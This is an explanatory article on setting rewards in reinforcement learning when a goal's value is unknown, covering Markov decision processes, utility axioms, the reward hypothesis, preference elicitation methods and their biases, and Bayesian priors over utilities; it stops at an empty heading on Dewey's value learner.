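# Setting rewards for goals whose value is not known in advance

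## Why a task can need a reward before anyone knows its worth

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can over time. Somebody has to decide how much reward each outcome gives. In chess this is easy: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is much harder for an assistant that must divide its days between answering letters, mending equipment and starting a piece of research, because nobody may know what the research is worth until someone has looked into it or carried it out. Work on this problem comes from decision theory, economics and computer science. Most of it builds on the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice, and expected utility, an account of what a number attached to an outcome means.

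### Rewards and long-term value

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for every action in every state. "Markov" means that the probabilities and the rewards depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Later rewards usually count for less than present ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps from now contributes 0.81. The long-term value of a state under a policy is then

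V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that may come next. In words, it is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever follows. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the long-term value of taking action a now and following the policy from then on. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total from the starting state.

An agent compares policies by the rewards they might collect, so each reward needs a value before the agent can choose. For example, an agent choosing today between a familiar job and an unexamined one needs a number for both. If the unexamined job's reward is left blank, a computer program will usually treat it as zero, which already implies how that job compares with everything else.

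An agent can estimate transition probabilities by watching what happens after its actions, but experience alone does not supply the rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that rewards reflect a particular user's goals and can be observed directly only where performance has a simple objective measure. They call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement-learning literature.

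### What the numbers mean

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of such numbers in the 1940s. They asked when a person choosing between gambles acts as if she were maximizing the expected value of some function of the outcomes. Their answer is that her preferences must satisfy four axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with fruit and chocolate. Completeness requires that for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles in her preferences. Independence requires, for example, that if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if she prefers, say, an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there is some probability p at which she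 is indifferent between getting the banana for certain and a gamble that yields the apple with probability p and the chocolate otherwise.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected u. The proof builds the function. Give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best outcome utility 1; the utility of anything in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having it for certain and gambling on the best against the worst. (The same comparison, the standard gamble, also serves to measure utilities in practice.)

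The utility function is unique only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because the expected value of every gamble changes in the same way and their order is preserved. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in their zero point and the size of a degree. Calling a project "worth 0.5" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the two anchor outcomes, and even then it doesn't mean that the project is half as good as the best outcome in an absolute sense. Differences in utility can still be compared meaningfully. If three outcomes have utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the two gaps are equal on every permissible scale.

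### Why a constant can change the best policy

The agent receives a reward at each step and adds them up. If some courses of action last longer than others, adding the same constant to every reward can change which course has the highest total.

Suppose an agent has to leave a building and receives −1 for every step, without discounting. A short corridor takes 3 steps to the exit and a long one takes 8, so the totals are −3 and −8 and the short corridor is better. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes the totals to 3 and 8, which makes the long corridor better. If the agent can also walk in circles, its best policy is then never to leave. Doubling the original rewards instead would keep the short corridor better, with totals of −6 and −16. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) state in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant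 from every reward makes it best to finish as fast as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it best to put off finishing.

This problem does not arise in a task that never ends, because a constant c on every step adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy. De Asis and colleagues use this fact to fix the problem in episodic tasks. They treat the end of an episode as an endless loop with zero reward, and apply the shift inside the loop as well by adding c/(1 − γ) on the final step. Long and short episodes then gain the same total, so the order of the policies does not change.

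This problem arises in practice when people infer rewards from human judgements. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes and criticises a common method in which a person compares two clips of behaviour of equal length and software looks for a reward function whose totals over the clips predict her choices. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the constant cannot be inferred from her choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that where tasks vary in length, different constants fit the same choices equally well but can lead to different best policies, for instance by changing whether it is desirable to end the task. One remedy in that paper is again to add a loop with zero reward after the end. This in effect makes "finished"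 the zero point, so every activity needs a number relative to having stopped. If an activity's reward is left blank and the blank is treated as zero, the activity is in effect rated as neither better nor worse than doing nothing more.

### Three kinds of ignorance

People who say that they do not know what a goal is worth may be in very different situations.

Often the person has a preference but cannot state a number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from earlier work by Michael Littman and colleagues: it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Someone who would struggle to price either may still say at once which she minds more. Well-chosen questions can reveal such a preference.

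In other cases the worth depends on unknown consequences. A laboratory director may know quite precisely how much she would value a working vaccine or a failed trial, but not which one a research programme will produce. Expected utility already covers this case, since she can average the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent would learn nothing by asking more about her preferences, but it might learn something from a forecast or a pilot study.

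A person may also not have formed a preference yet. Someone who has never played an instrument may have no settled view of what ten years of the cello would be worth to her, and questioning her will not uncover one. Sometimes a person can form the preference only by pursuing the goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an unformed preference from indifference. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana has made a judgement, which is all completeness requires, but someone who cannot rank justice against mercy may not have made one. If an interviewer presses a person without a formed preference for a number, she may give one, but it may depend more on the wording of the question than on anything she values.

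Most real goals involve all three kinds of doubt, but distinguishing them is useful because one calls for asking, another for investigating, and the third for trying the thing. A probability distribution over the goal's possible worth can express any of them, so it does not show which action would reduce the doubt.

### Why people find rewards hard to specify

Even when preferences are settled and consequences are known, writing a reward function is laborious. Regan and Boutilier give three reasons.

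People have to translate "good" and "bad" into precise numbers, which decision analysts have long known is extremely difficult. They also have to do it for every combination of state and action, so the number of rewards grows quickly. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, a program shares three units of computing resource between two servers, each with three levels of demand. Even this small problem has 90 states and 10 actions, so it needs 900 rewards. A person can shorten the list by scoring features of a state separately and adding up the scores, but only if her preferences can be broken down that way.

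People also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A state can seem good because of what it makes reachable, even if being in it is worth nothing in itself. Suppose that finishing a job earns a reward of 1, that the agent must first fetch a tool, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Fetching the tool has an immediate reward of 0 and a long-term value of 0.9. A designer who asks how good it is to fetch the tool may well answer 0.9, but if that becomes the reward, the agent will count the benefit twice. It will value fetching the tool and finishing the job at 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and will choose this over a different job that gives 1.5 at once. Worse, if the agent can put the tool back and fetch it again, a reward of 0.9 on every second step is worth about 4.7 over an endless future, so the agent will never finish the job.

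There is evidence that people judge this way. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall, one in which the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it, and one in which it escapes a crash with a scrape. The rewards inside the clips favour the first, because only the second contains a penalty. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will still prefer the second, because they look at where each clip leaves the car. They also collected human preferences in a simulated grid world and compared two models of how people choose. A model in which people judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions predicted the preferences better than one in which people add up the rewards inside the clip. Abel and colleagues cite a related finding by James MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy,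 not only its current state. A number that a person gives for a single step may therefore be a long-term value instead of a reward for that step. Regan and Boutilier's method deals with imprecise numbers, and they leave the confusion between reward and long-term value for later work.

### The reward hypothesis and its limits

All this effort assumes that a suitable reward function exists. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated this assumption explicitly as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

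Bowling and colleagues define a goal formally as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that every goal has rewards and discounts that rank policies in the same order as the goal does. A weak version is true if the goal satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Given a utility for each history, one can reward the agent at every step by the amount that step raised the utility of the history so far. However, this reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent or observer with limited memory might not be able to compute it.

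For a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they name temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two gambles over what happens later, and let t be a step that comes before either. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of both may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which can vary from step to step, but it may not do anything else. If γ(t) is 1, a person who is going to experience one of two histories on the flip of a fair coin must not care which of the two has the extra step in front of it. Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ with

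u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h, where the empty history has utility 0. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. No constant is free any longer, which agrees with the corridor example: once "nothing further happens" has utility 0, a bonus on every step changes the preferences themselves. The result also carries over, with histories of the designer's own observations in place of the agent's, to the usual situation in which one party holds the goal and another pursues it.

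Some goals fail these conditions. Abel and colleagues had earlier imagined a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only rewards. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward function captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states record only the agent's position.

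In a smaller case, an agent visits two states and can take either of two actions in each. Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. No reward can make these the only optimal policies. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, because one policy takes action 1 where the other takes action 2. A policy that takes action 1 in both states is then also optimal, even though Alice doesn't accept it.

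Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every condition some of the sets had no matching reward. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports failure otherwise. Finally, they show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to find a suitable reward even if she knows exactly what she wants.

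Bowling and colleagues reply that the two-state task violates their fifth axiom and that a richer description of the state resolves the problem. The same fix works for the grid task. If the state records the direction of the last move, a reward for repeating that direction becomes Markov. This reply seems right, but a richer state means more rewards to specify, and Regan and Boutilier already had the number of rewards among their complaints.

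Other goals conflict with the older axioms, and enlarging the state does not resolve the conflict. Consider a taxi firm that wants the highest earnings subject to an average safety score of at least 0. Plan A earns 4 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1, so the firm must choose A. Now mix each plan half and half with plan C, which earns 0 and scores +1. The mixture with A earns 2 and scores 0.5, and the mixture with B earns 5 and scores 0. Both are permissible, so the firm now prefers the mixture with B, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals like this can also violate continuity, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when tasks with several objectives or particular attitudes to risk have a Markov reward.

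*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. This matters most for preferences that have not yet formed, because completeness is the axiom they are most likely to violate. For the other two kinds of ignorance, the theorem offers some reassurance because it establishes that a reward function exists for a person with coherent preferences. But it does not specify the reward values, and a designer who does not know them still has to act.

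### A repair or a new project

A small example shows this problem. Each day an agent can either carry out a repair or work on a new project. Worth is measured on a scale from 0, the worst outcome under consideration, to 1, the best. Everybody agrees that the repair is worth 0.5. The project's worth is fixed, but nobody knows it yet. It is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4.

| Job | Worth for the day | Probability |
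|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.5 | 1 |
| New project | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New project | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The example deliberately leaves out several of the complications above. Both jobs take exactly one day, so adding a constant to each day's reward could not change which is better. Neither job affects what the agent can do tomorrow, so nobody can mistake long-term value for immediate reward. Only the ignorance about the project remains, and the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 could describe any of its three kinds: doubt about how much the user cares for the project, about what it will achieve, or about what she will come to think of it once it is under way. Asking the user can settle the matter only if she already knows the answer.

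## Questions that turn preferences into numbers

Suppose the user in this example has a view of the new project but cannot state it as a number. Decision analysts and health economists handle this by asking people questions that make them choose between options, then working out the number from their choices. Asking her to rate the project from 0 to 1 would not help much, because few people have an intuitive sense of such a scale. Health economists use numbers worked out from choices to compare treatments, and much of the evidence on how well such questions work comes from medicine.

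### Adjusting an option until the person is indifferent

The standard gamble is an interview based on the comparison in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. The interviewer varies the probability p of the best outcome in a lottery until the user is indifferent between the lottery and the option being valued. If she is indifferent between a day on the project and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, the lottery's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a day on the project also has a utility of 0.9.

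Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give a typical medical version. The interviewer describes a health problem and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death, then asks whether the patient would take the pill. The interviewer repeats the question with other values of p until the answer changes. Interviewers can choose these values by titration, which lowers p from the top in small steps, by ping-pong, which alternates between high and low values, or by binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. In *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states in the United Kingdom*, interviewers used ping-pong and scored death as 0 and full health as 1. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire in patients* mentions an earlier attempt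 at titration by post that failed because many patients did not understand what to do.

The standard gamble gives the right utility only if people treat the probabilities as stated. Suppose a health state is worth 0.85 to a patient, but she reacts to a 5% risk of death as if it were 15%. She will be indifferent at p = 0.95, and the interviewer will record a utility of 0.95. Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* avoids this error by using pairs of gambles in which the probability cancels out. Suppose a coin may be biased, and a person is indifferent between a gamble that pays $100 on heads and $20 on tails and one that pays $130 on heads and $10 on tails. She is also indifferent between $130 on heads with $20 on tails and $170 on heads with $10 on tails. In both cases, the larger prize on heads makes up for getting $10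 instead of $20 on tails. The step from $100 to $130 must therefore add as much utility as the step from $130 to $170, whatever she believes about the coin. This method requires a few more questions than the standard gamble.

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as a given gamble. To find it, the interviewer holds the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount. If the person would swap a coin flip between $0 and $100 for $40 but no less, then $40 has utility 0.5 on a scale where $0 is 0 and $100 is 1. The method works only for outcomes that come in fine steps, such as money.

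People who name a selling price may be tempted to haggle, so experimenters often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The person owns a ticket for the gamble and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the ticket for that offer; otherwise she keeps the ticket and plays the gamble. Her best plan is to name what the ticket is worth to her, because a higher price could make her miss an offer above that value and a lower one could make her sell for less than it.

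In the time trade-off, people give up years of life instead of accepting risk. In *Patient preferences and health state utilities associated with the treatment process*, participants first ranked four descriptions of HIV treatment and then made a series of choices over a 20-year horizon. Someone who is indifferent between 20 years in a health state and 15 years in full health gives that state a utility of 15/20, or 0.75. This calculation makes sense only if the share of remaining life a person would give up is the same however long that life is. *Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits* calls this condition constant proportional trade-off. A person who cares much more about the next five years than about the last five will violate it, and her answer will then reflect her view of time as well as her view of the illness.

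### Yes-or-no questions and comparisons

An interviewer can also use a bound query, fixing p and asking only whether the person prefers the outcome or the lottery. With p = 0.6, preferring a day on the project means its utility is above 0.6, and preferring the lottery means it is below. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, notes that such questions are easier to answer than a request for the exact p at which she is indifferent, but give much less information. Four of them, each halving the remaining range, narrow the utility to one sixteenth of the scale.

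Often nobody needs even that. In the prenatal testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied, more than 70 outcomes were possible, and finding an indifference point for each would take a very long interview. They therefore ask one yes-or-no question about an outcome and may then move to another, according to which answer would help the decision most. (How to pick that question is a subject of its own.)

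In a pairwise comparison, the person says whether she prefers A to B, with no lottery involved. Choosing A implies that u(A) > u(B). If she picks one option out of k, she supplies k − 1 such inequalities. In reinforcement learning the two options are usually trajectories, meaning records of what an agent did over several steps, like the clips in Knox and colleagues' work. Their doubts about whether people compare total rewards apply here too.

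Comparisons are quick to make, but they give only an order. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, note that an expert may be unable to compare some trajectories, which a single number per trajectory cannot express. They instead give each trajectory a list of numbers and rank one above another only if it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. Two trajectories are incomparable when each is higher than the other on at least one number. Finding the shortest list that fits a given set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

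### The Bradley-Terry model of mistakes

The inequality u(A) > u(B) is too strict for real people, who sometimes choose the option they value less. The Bradley-Terry model replaces it with a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_A − u_B))).

Suppose the user values the project at 0.9 and the repair at 0.5, and that b = 5. Then b(u_A − u_B) = 5 × 0.4 = 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability that she chooses the project is 1/1.135, or about 0.88, so she will pick the repair roughly one time in eight. If she valued the project at 0.55 instead, the probability of choosing it would fall to about 0.56. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the form common in reward learning, which replaces the utilities with the total rewards of two trajectories and sets b to 1.

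The parameter b describes how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher utility. At b = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, whatever their utilities, and as b grows the probability that she chooses the better one approaches 1. With the utilities above, that probability is 0.60 at b = 1 and more than 0.999 at b = 20.

Using a single b for all questions is a strong assumption, because it means that only the gap in utility affects how often she errs. She would err as often when choosing between two long legal contracts as between two fruits with the same gap. The usual estimates also treat her mistakes as independent, so asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers would eventually reveal her preference. Under this model, she also chooses each of two equally good options half the time, however the interviewer words the question.

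A person's mistakes help show how much she prefers one outcome to another. If she always chooses A over B, her choices show only that she prefers A. If she chooses A 88% of the time, the model implies that b(u_A − u_B) is about 2. A utility gap of 0.4 with b = 5 would give that result, but so would a gap of 0.2 with b = 10. Comparisons that include both anchor outcomes can distinguish these cases, because the gap between the anchors is 1 by definition. Without them, an analyst may mistake consistency for strong preference. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) examines a similar difficulty when researchers estimate people's attitude to risk and their consistency from the same choices.

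### Prices that contradict choices

Different instruments disagree even on average, which would not happen if people made only random mistakes. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this using pairs of bets with nearly equal expected winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the study, 173 students chose one hypothetical bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named a minimum selling price for each bet on its own.

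| Bet chosen | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet about half the time but usually put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested whether careless answers could explain this. They assumed that each student had the same true preference in both tasks and slipped at random, perhaps more often in one task than in the other. No split of true preferences fitted the data. The closest was half and half, which would have made the two kinds of contradiction equally common. Instead, students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the time, and did the reverse 3.1% of the time.

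They suggest that people process the two questions differently. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more often students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the gap between the prizes was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). Contradictions were rarer with buying prices, though 46 of 66 students still contradicted themselves more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

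In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel under the random-offer procedure. Each saw every bet three times and heard his earlier answers before giving the final one. Six reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes. The experimenter then pressed these eleven to resolve the conflict and, if necessary, showed them how someone could use it to take their points through a cycle of trades. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three after seeing the cycle. Two refused, insisting that both answers showed their true feelings.

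Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments, published as *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), with the stated aim of discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted despite their changes of method. Grether and Plott found them more common with real money at stake, although that conclusion depends on how one counts reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports them among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino as well. Collins and James (2015) argue that the form of the answer and random choice together explain the pattern, so the kind of random error in the Bradley-Terry model may explain part of it but not all.

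Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund found a well-known pattern of risk attitudes, including a taste for long shots, when participants priced gambles. When the participants instead chose between each gamble and its expected value, individual decisions looked no different from random choice. In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues found that the other options on offer strongly affect people's certainty equivalents for a gamble. Boutilier cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and others in which students who had been given a $6 mug at random asked a median of $5.79 for it, while the others offered $2.25. A designer who learns a reward from selling prices would therefore get a different number from a designer who uses buying prices.

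### Does questioning create the preference?

Even the order of the questions can change the result. In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations* (1998), Lenert, Cher and colleagues randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in search procedure, titration or ping-pong. The volunteers used both the standard gamble and the time trade-off to value life with two sets of symptoms of Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited illness. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. Together, the choice of search procedure and the choice of instrument changed the average value of the same health state by as much as 0.28.

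The differences persisted when the volunteers repeated the exercise in the second and third weeks. Lenert and colleagues conclude that utilities are "heavily influenced by, if not created during, the process of elicitation". A study by the health economist Brazier compared two variants of the standard gamble and found that they produced significantly different values, and that the order in which they were used also affected the results. When the respondents were questioned afterwards, their replies suggested that the method had influenced them.

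The persistence of the gap is weaker evidence that preferences are constructed than it seems. A biased method can produce the same gap every time even if people have settled preferences, just as a faulty thermometer can read two degrees too high every week. *Time trade-off*, a review of that method's variants, points out that titration ends sooner for some answers than for others, so some of the bias may come from respondents giving those answers to finish early. The volunteers were also healthy people imagining a disease that few of them had probably ever thought about, so they are likely to have had no settled preference. A patient who has lived with the disease for years might be harder to sway.

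Chajewska and colleagues argue that answers are most reliable far from the point of indifference and most error-prone near it. The Bradley-Terry model has the same property, since a wide gap in utility makes a mistake unlikely. A moderate bias also may not change the answer to a coarse question. If one procedure puts the project at 0.60 and another at 0.88, both still put it above the repair at 0.5. If they put it at 0.40 and 0.68, the ranking depends on the procedure, and asking for a second decimal place won't help. There is also some evidence in favour of asking people to choose between options. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues found in *How to measure time preferences* that the size and order of the options influenced people's choices between sooner and later rewards. But people understood these questions better than requests for a matching amount, and their choices better predicted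 real behaviour such as smoking.

However, answers can be unreliable even when people are far from indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Students who chose the safer bet and later contradicted themselves gave an average rating of 3.10, against 3.06 for those who stayed consistent, so the reversals did not come from people who were nearly indifferent. Wording can also reverse a clear majority preference. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, which Boutilier describes, 72% of people preferred saving 200 of 600 lives for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

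The reply therefore works best against random mistakes and modest shifts. It supports asking coarse questions, and phrasing them as choices if the agent will have to choose. It gives no reason to believe that a stable preference lies behind every answer, and it does not help someone who wrongly predicts how much she will enjoy the project once she starts.

### Different rewards behind the same answers

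Even if a person has settled preferences and never makes a mistake, her answers may fit many different rewards. If she prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 fit her answers, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. These sets differ by more than the choice of zero and unit, which doesn't affect her decisions. With the first set she should take B for certain over a coin flip between A and C, and with the second she should take the coin flip. More comparisons among the same three outcomes cannot show which set is right, but one bound query about B would.

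Watching what a person does leaves similar gaps. Lazzati and Metelli use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit the observed behavior. In their example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. He may always like to drive fast, or he may break the limit only when he is late. His behavior so far fits both explanations, but on a day when he has time to spare, he would drive at 100 under the first and 50 under the second.

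Many algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set. That is safe only if every reward in the set gives the same result for the purpose at hand. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the reward whose largest possible error for that purpose is smallest. For the driver, this reward predicts 75 km/h. It can be wrong by at most 25 km/h, while either of the original rewards could be wrong by 50. But he will certainly not drive at 75, so this reward is a poor choice for anyone who wants to know his motives. A different purpose may need a different reward, even with the same data.

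Attitudes to risk make the problem worse, because most methods for learning rewards from behaviour assume that people maximise their expected total reward. Imagine someone who wants as much money as possible but dislikes risk, so she takes a certain $50 over an even chance of $150 or nothing. The gamble is worth $75 on average, so a method that ignores risk can explain her choice only by assigning the $150 prize at most twice the reward of the $50 prize. It will then wrongly predict that she would like two payments of $50 at least as much as one payment of $150.

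Lazzati and Metelli address this in another paper, *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2025). They describe a person by a reward r for each step, which represents the task, and a utility U of the total reward, which represents her attitude to risk. She picks the policy with the highest expected value of U(r₁ + r₂ + …). If U is a straight line, she is indifferent to risk. If it flattens as the total grows, she avoids risk, and if it steepens, she seeks it. When each action has only one possible result, any U that increases with total reward leads to the same choices, so U can be inferred only from behaviour under uncertainty.

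They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards, given different amounts already earned. Ten people's answers changed with their earnings. For example, someone with $1,000 may take a gamble that she would refuse with nothing. A standard model, in which people choose based only on the current state, cannot reproduce this. Fifteen colleagues are too few to show how common this behaviour is, and the questions were hypothetical, but the answers show that it arises even in a very small problem.

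Risk and reward are still hard to identify after they are separated. Lazzati and Metelli take r as known and try to learn only U, but a single environment is still not enough to identify it. The woman who took the certain $50 could have a utility equal to the square root of the money, or to the money raised to the power 0.6, since both favour the $50. But if she is then offered a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $150, she should take the $100 under the first utility and gamble under the second.

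Observing her in more environments shrinks the set of utilities that fit her behavior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one remains if the observer knows all her best deterministic policies for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. Nobody can collect that much evidence, so a range of utilities will remain after any real interview or period of observation.

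## Putting probabilities on utilities

When many utilities still fit a person's answers, an agent that has to choose can assign each utility a probability. Chajewska and colleagues treat a patient's whole list of utilities as a random variable and revise its probability distribution after each answer. The agent's starting distribution is the prior over utilities. In the example of the repair and the new project, the prior assigns probability 0.6 to the project being worth 0.2 and probability 0.4 to it being worth 0.9.

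### Where the prior comes from

Medical centres often collect utilities from many patients to compare the costs and benefits of treatments. A doctor can regard a new patient as a random draw from such a population. Chajewska and colleagues estimated their prior from the utilities of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests. Clinicians had often used one "universal" utility function, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. A prior can represent these differences. A single bell curve, or Gaussian, describes people scattered around one typical view, and a mixture of Gaussians can describe several groups with quite different views.

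No such database exists for a project that nobody has tried. A designer can instead ask an expert for a range, but she must then choose a shape for the distribution. Suppose the expert says the project is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, most likely 0.4. A triangular distribution with these three points has a mean of about 0.47, slightly below the repair's 0.5. A flat distribution over the same range has a mean of exactly 0.5, which makes the two jobs equally good. If the expert can give only the range, the comparison depends on the shape the designer chooses, and a designer who cannot defend any shape may prefer a rule that uses only the bounds.

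The prior also limits what the agent can learn. If it assigns zero probability to a possible value of the goal, no later evidence can raise that probability.

### How an answer changes the distribution

Suppose the agent asks the user whether she prefers a day on the project to a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome, and she chooses the project. If she never makes mistakes, her answer rules out a worth of 0.2. If she makes mistakes as in the Bradley-Terry model with b = 5, she gives this answer with probability 0.82 when the project is worth 0.9 and with probability 0.12 when it is worth 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under it, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The products are 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.328 and 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, so the probability that the project is worth 0.9 rises from 0.4 to 0.82. The project's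 mean worth rises from 0.48 to 0.77. The opposite answer would have lowered the probability to 0.12 and the mean to 0.28.

A person's answer about one outcome may also be evidence about their utility for others. Chajewska and colleagues expect a woman's utility for one outcome involving Down's syndrome to be correlated with her utility for another. Suppose two such utilities each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.8. If the first turns out to be 0.7, the expected value of the second rises to 0.66. An interviewer who assumes the two are independent leaves the second at 0.5 and has to ask another question.

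The outcomes in the prenatal problem form over 2,400 pairs, and 51 women are too few to estimate so many correlations well. In their experiments, Chajewska and colleagues therefore assumed that the utilities were uncorrelated. They also suggest writing each utility as a sum of parts, such as one for the kind of test and one for the loss of a pregnancy. The prenatal problem then needs only 27 numbers, and the utilities of outcomes that share a part are correlated automatically.

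Correlations matter even more when the evidence is behaviour. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it by watching an expert act. The usual model of the expert resembles Bradley-Terry, with the long-term value Q(s, a) of each action in place of its utility. If the expert turns left, left probably has a higher long-term value than right, but adding 10 to both values would leave the choice equally likely. The observer may therefore know the difference quite well while remaining very uncertain about each value. If each value has a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.995, the standard deviation of the difference is only 1. An observer who ignored the correlation would calculate about 14 and lose the information that the expert's choice gave about the difference.

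Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model the correlations explicitly. They put the distribution on the long-term values, Q(s, a), and derive the rewards from them, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q(s, a) gives the reward in one step. Computing values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem again for each candidate reward. They tested the method on tasks including two Atari games, and describe it as the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels.

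### Dewey's value learner

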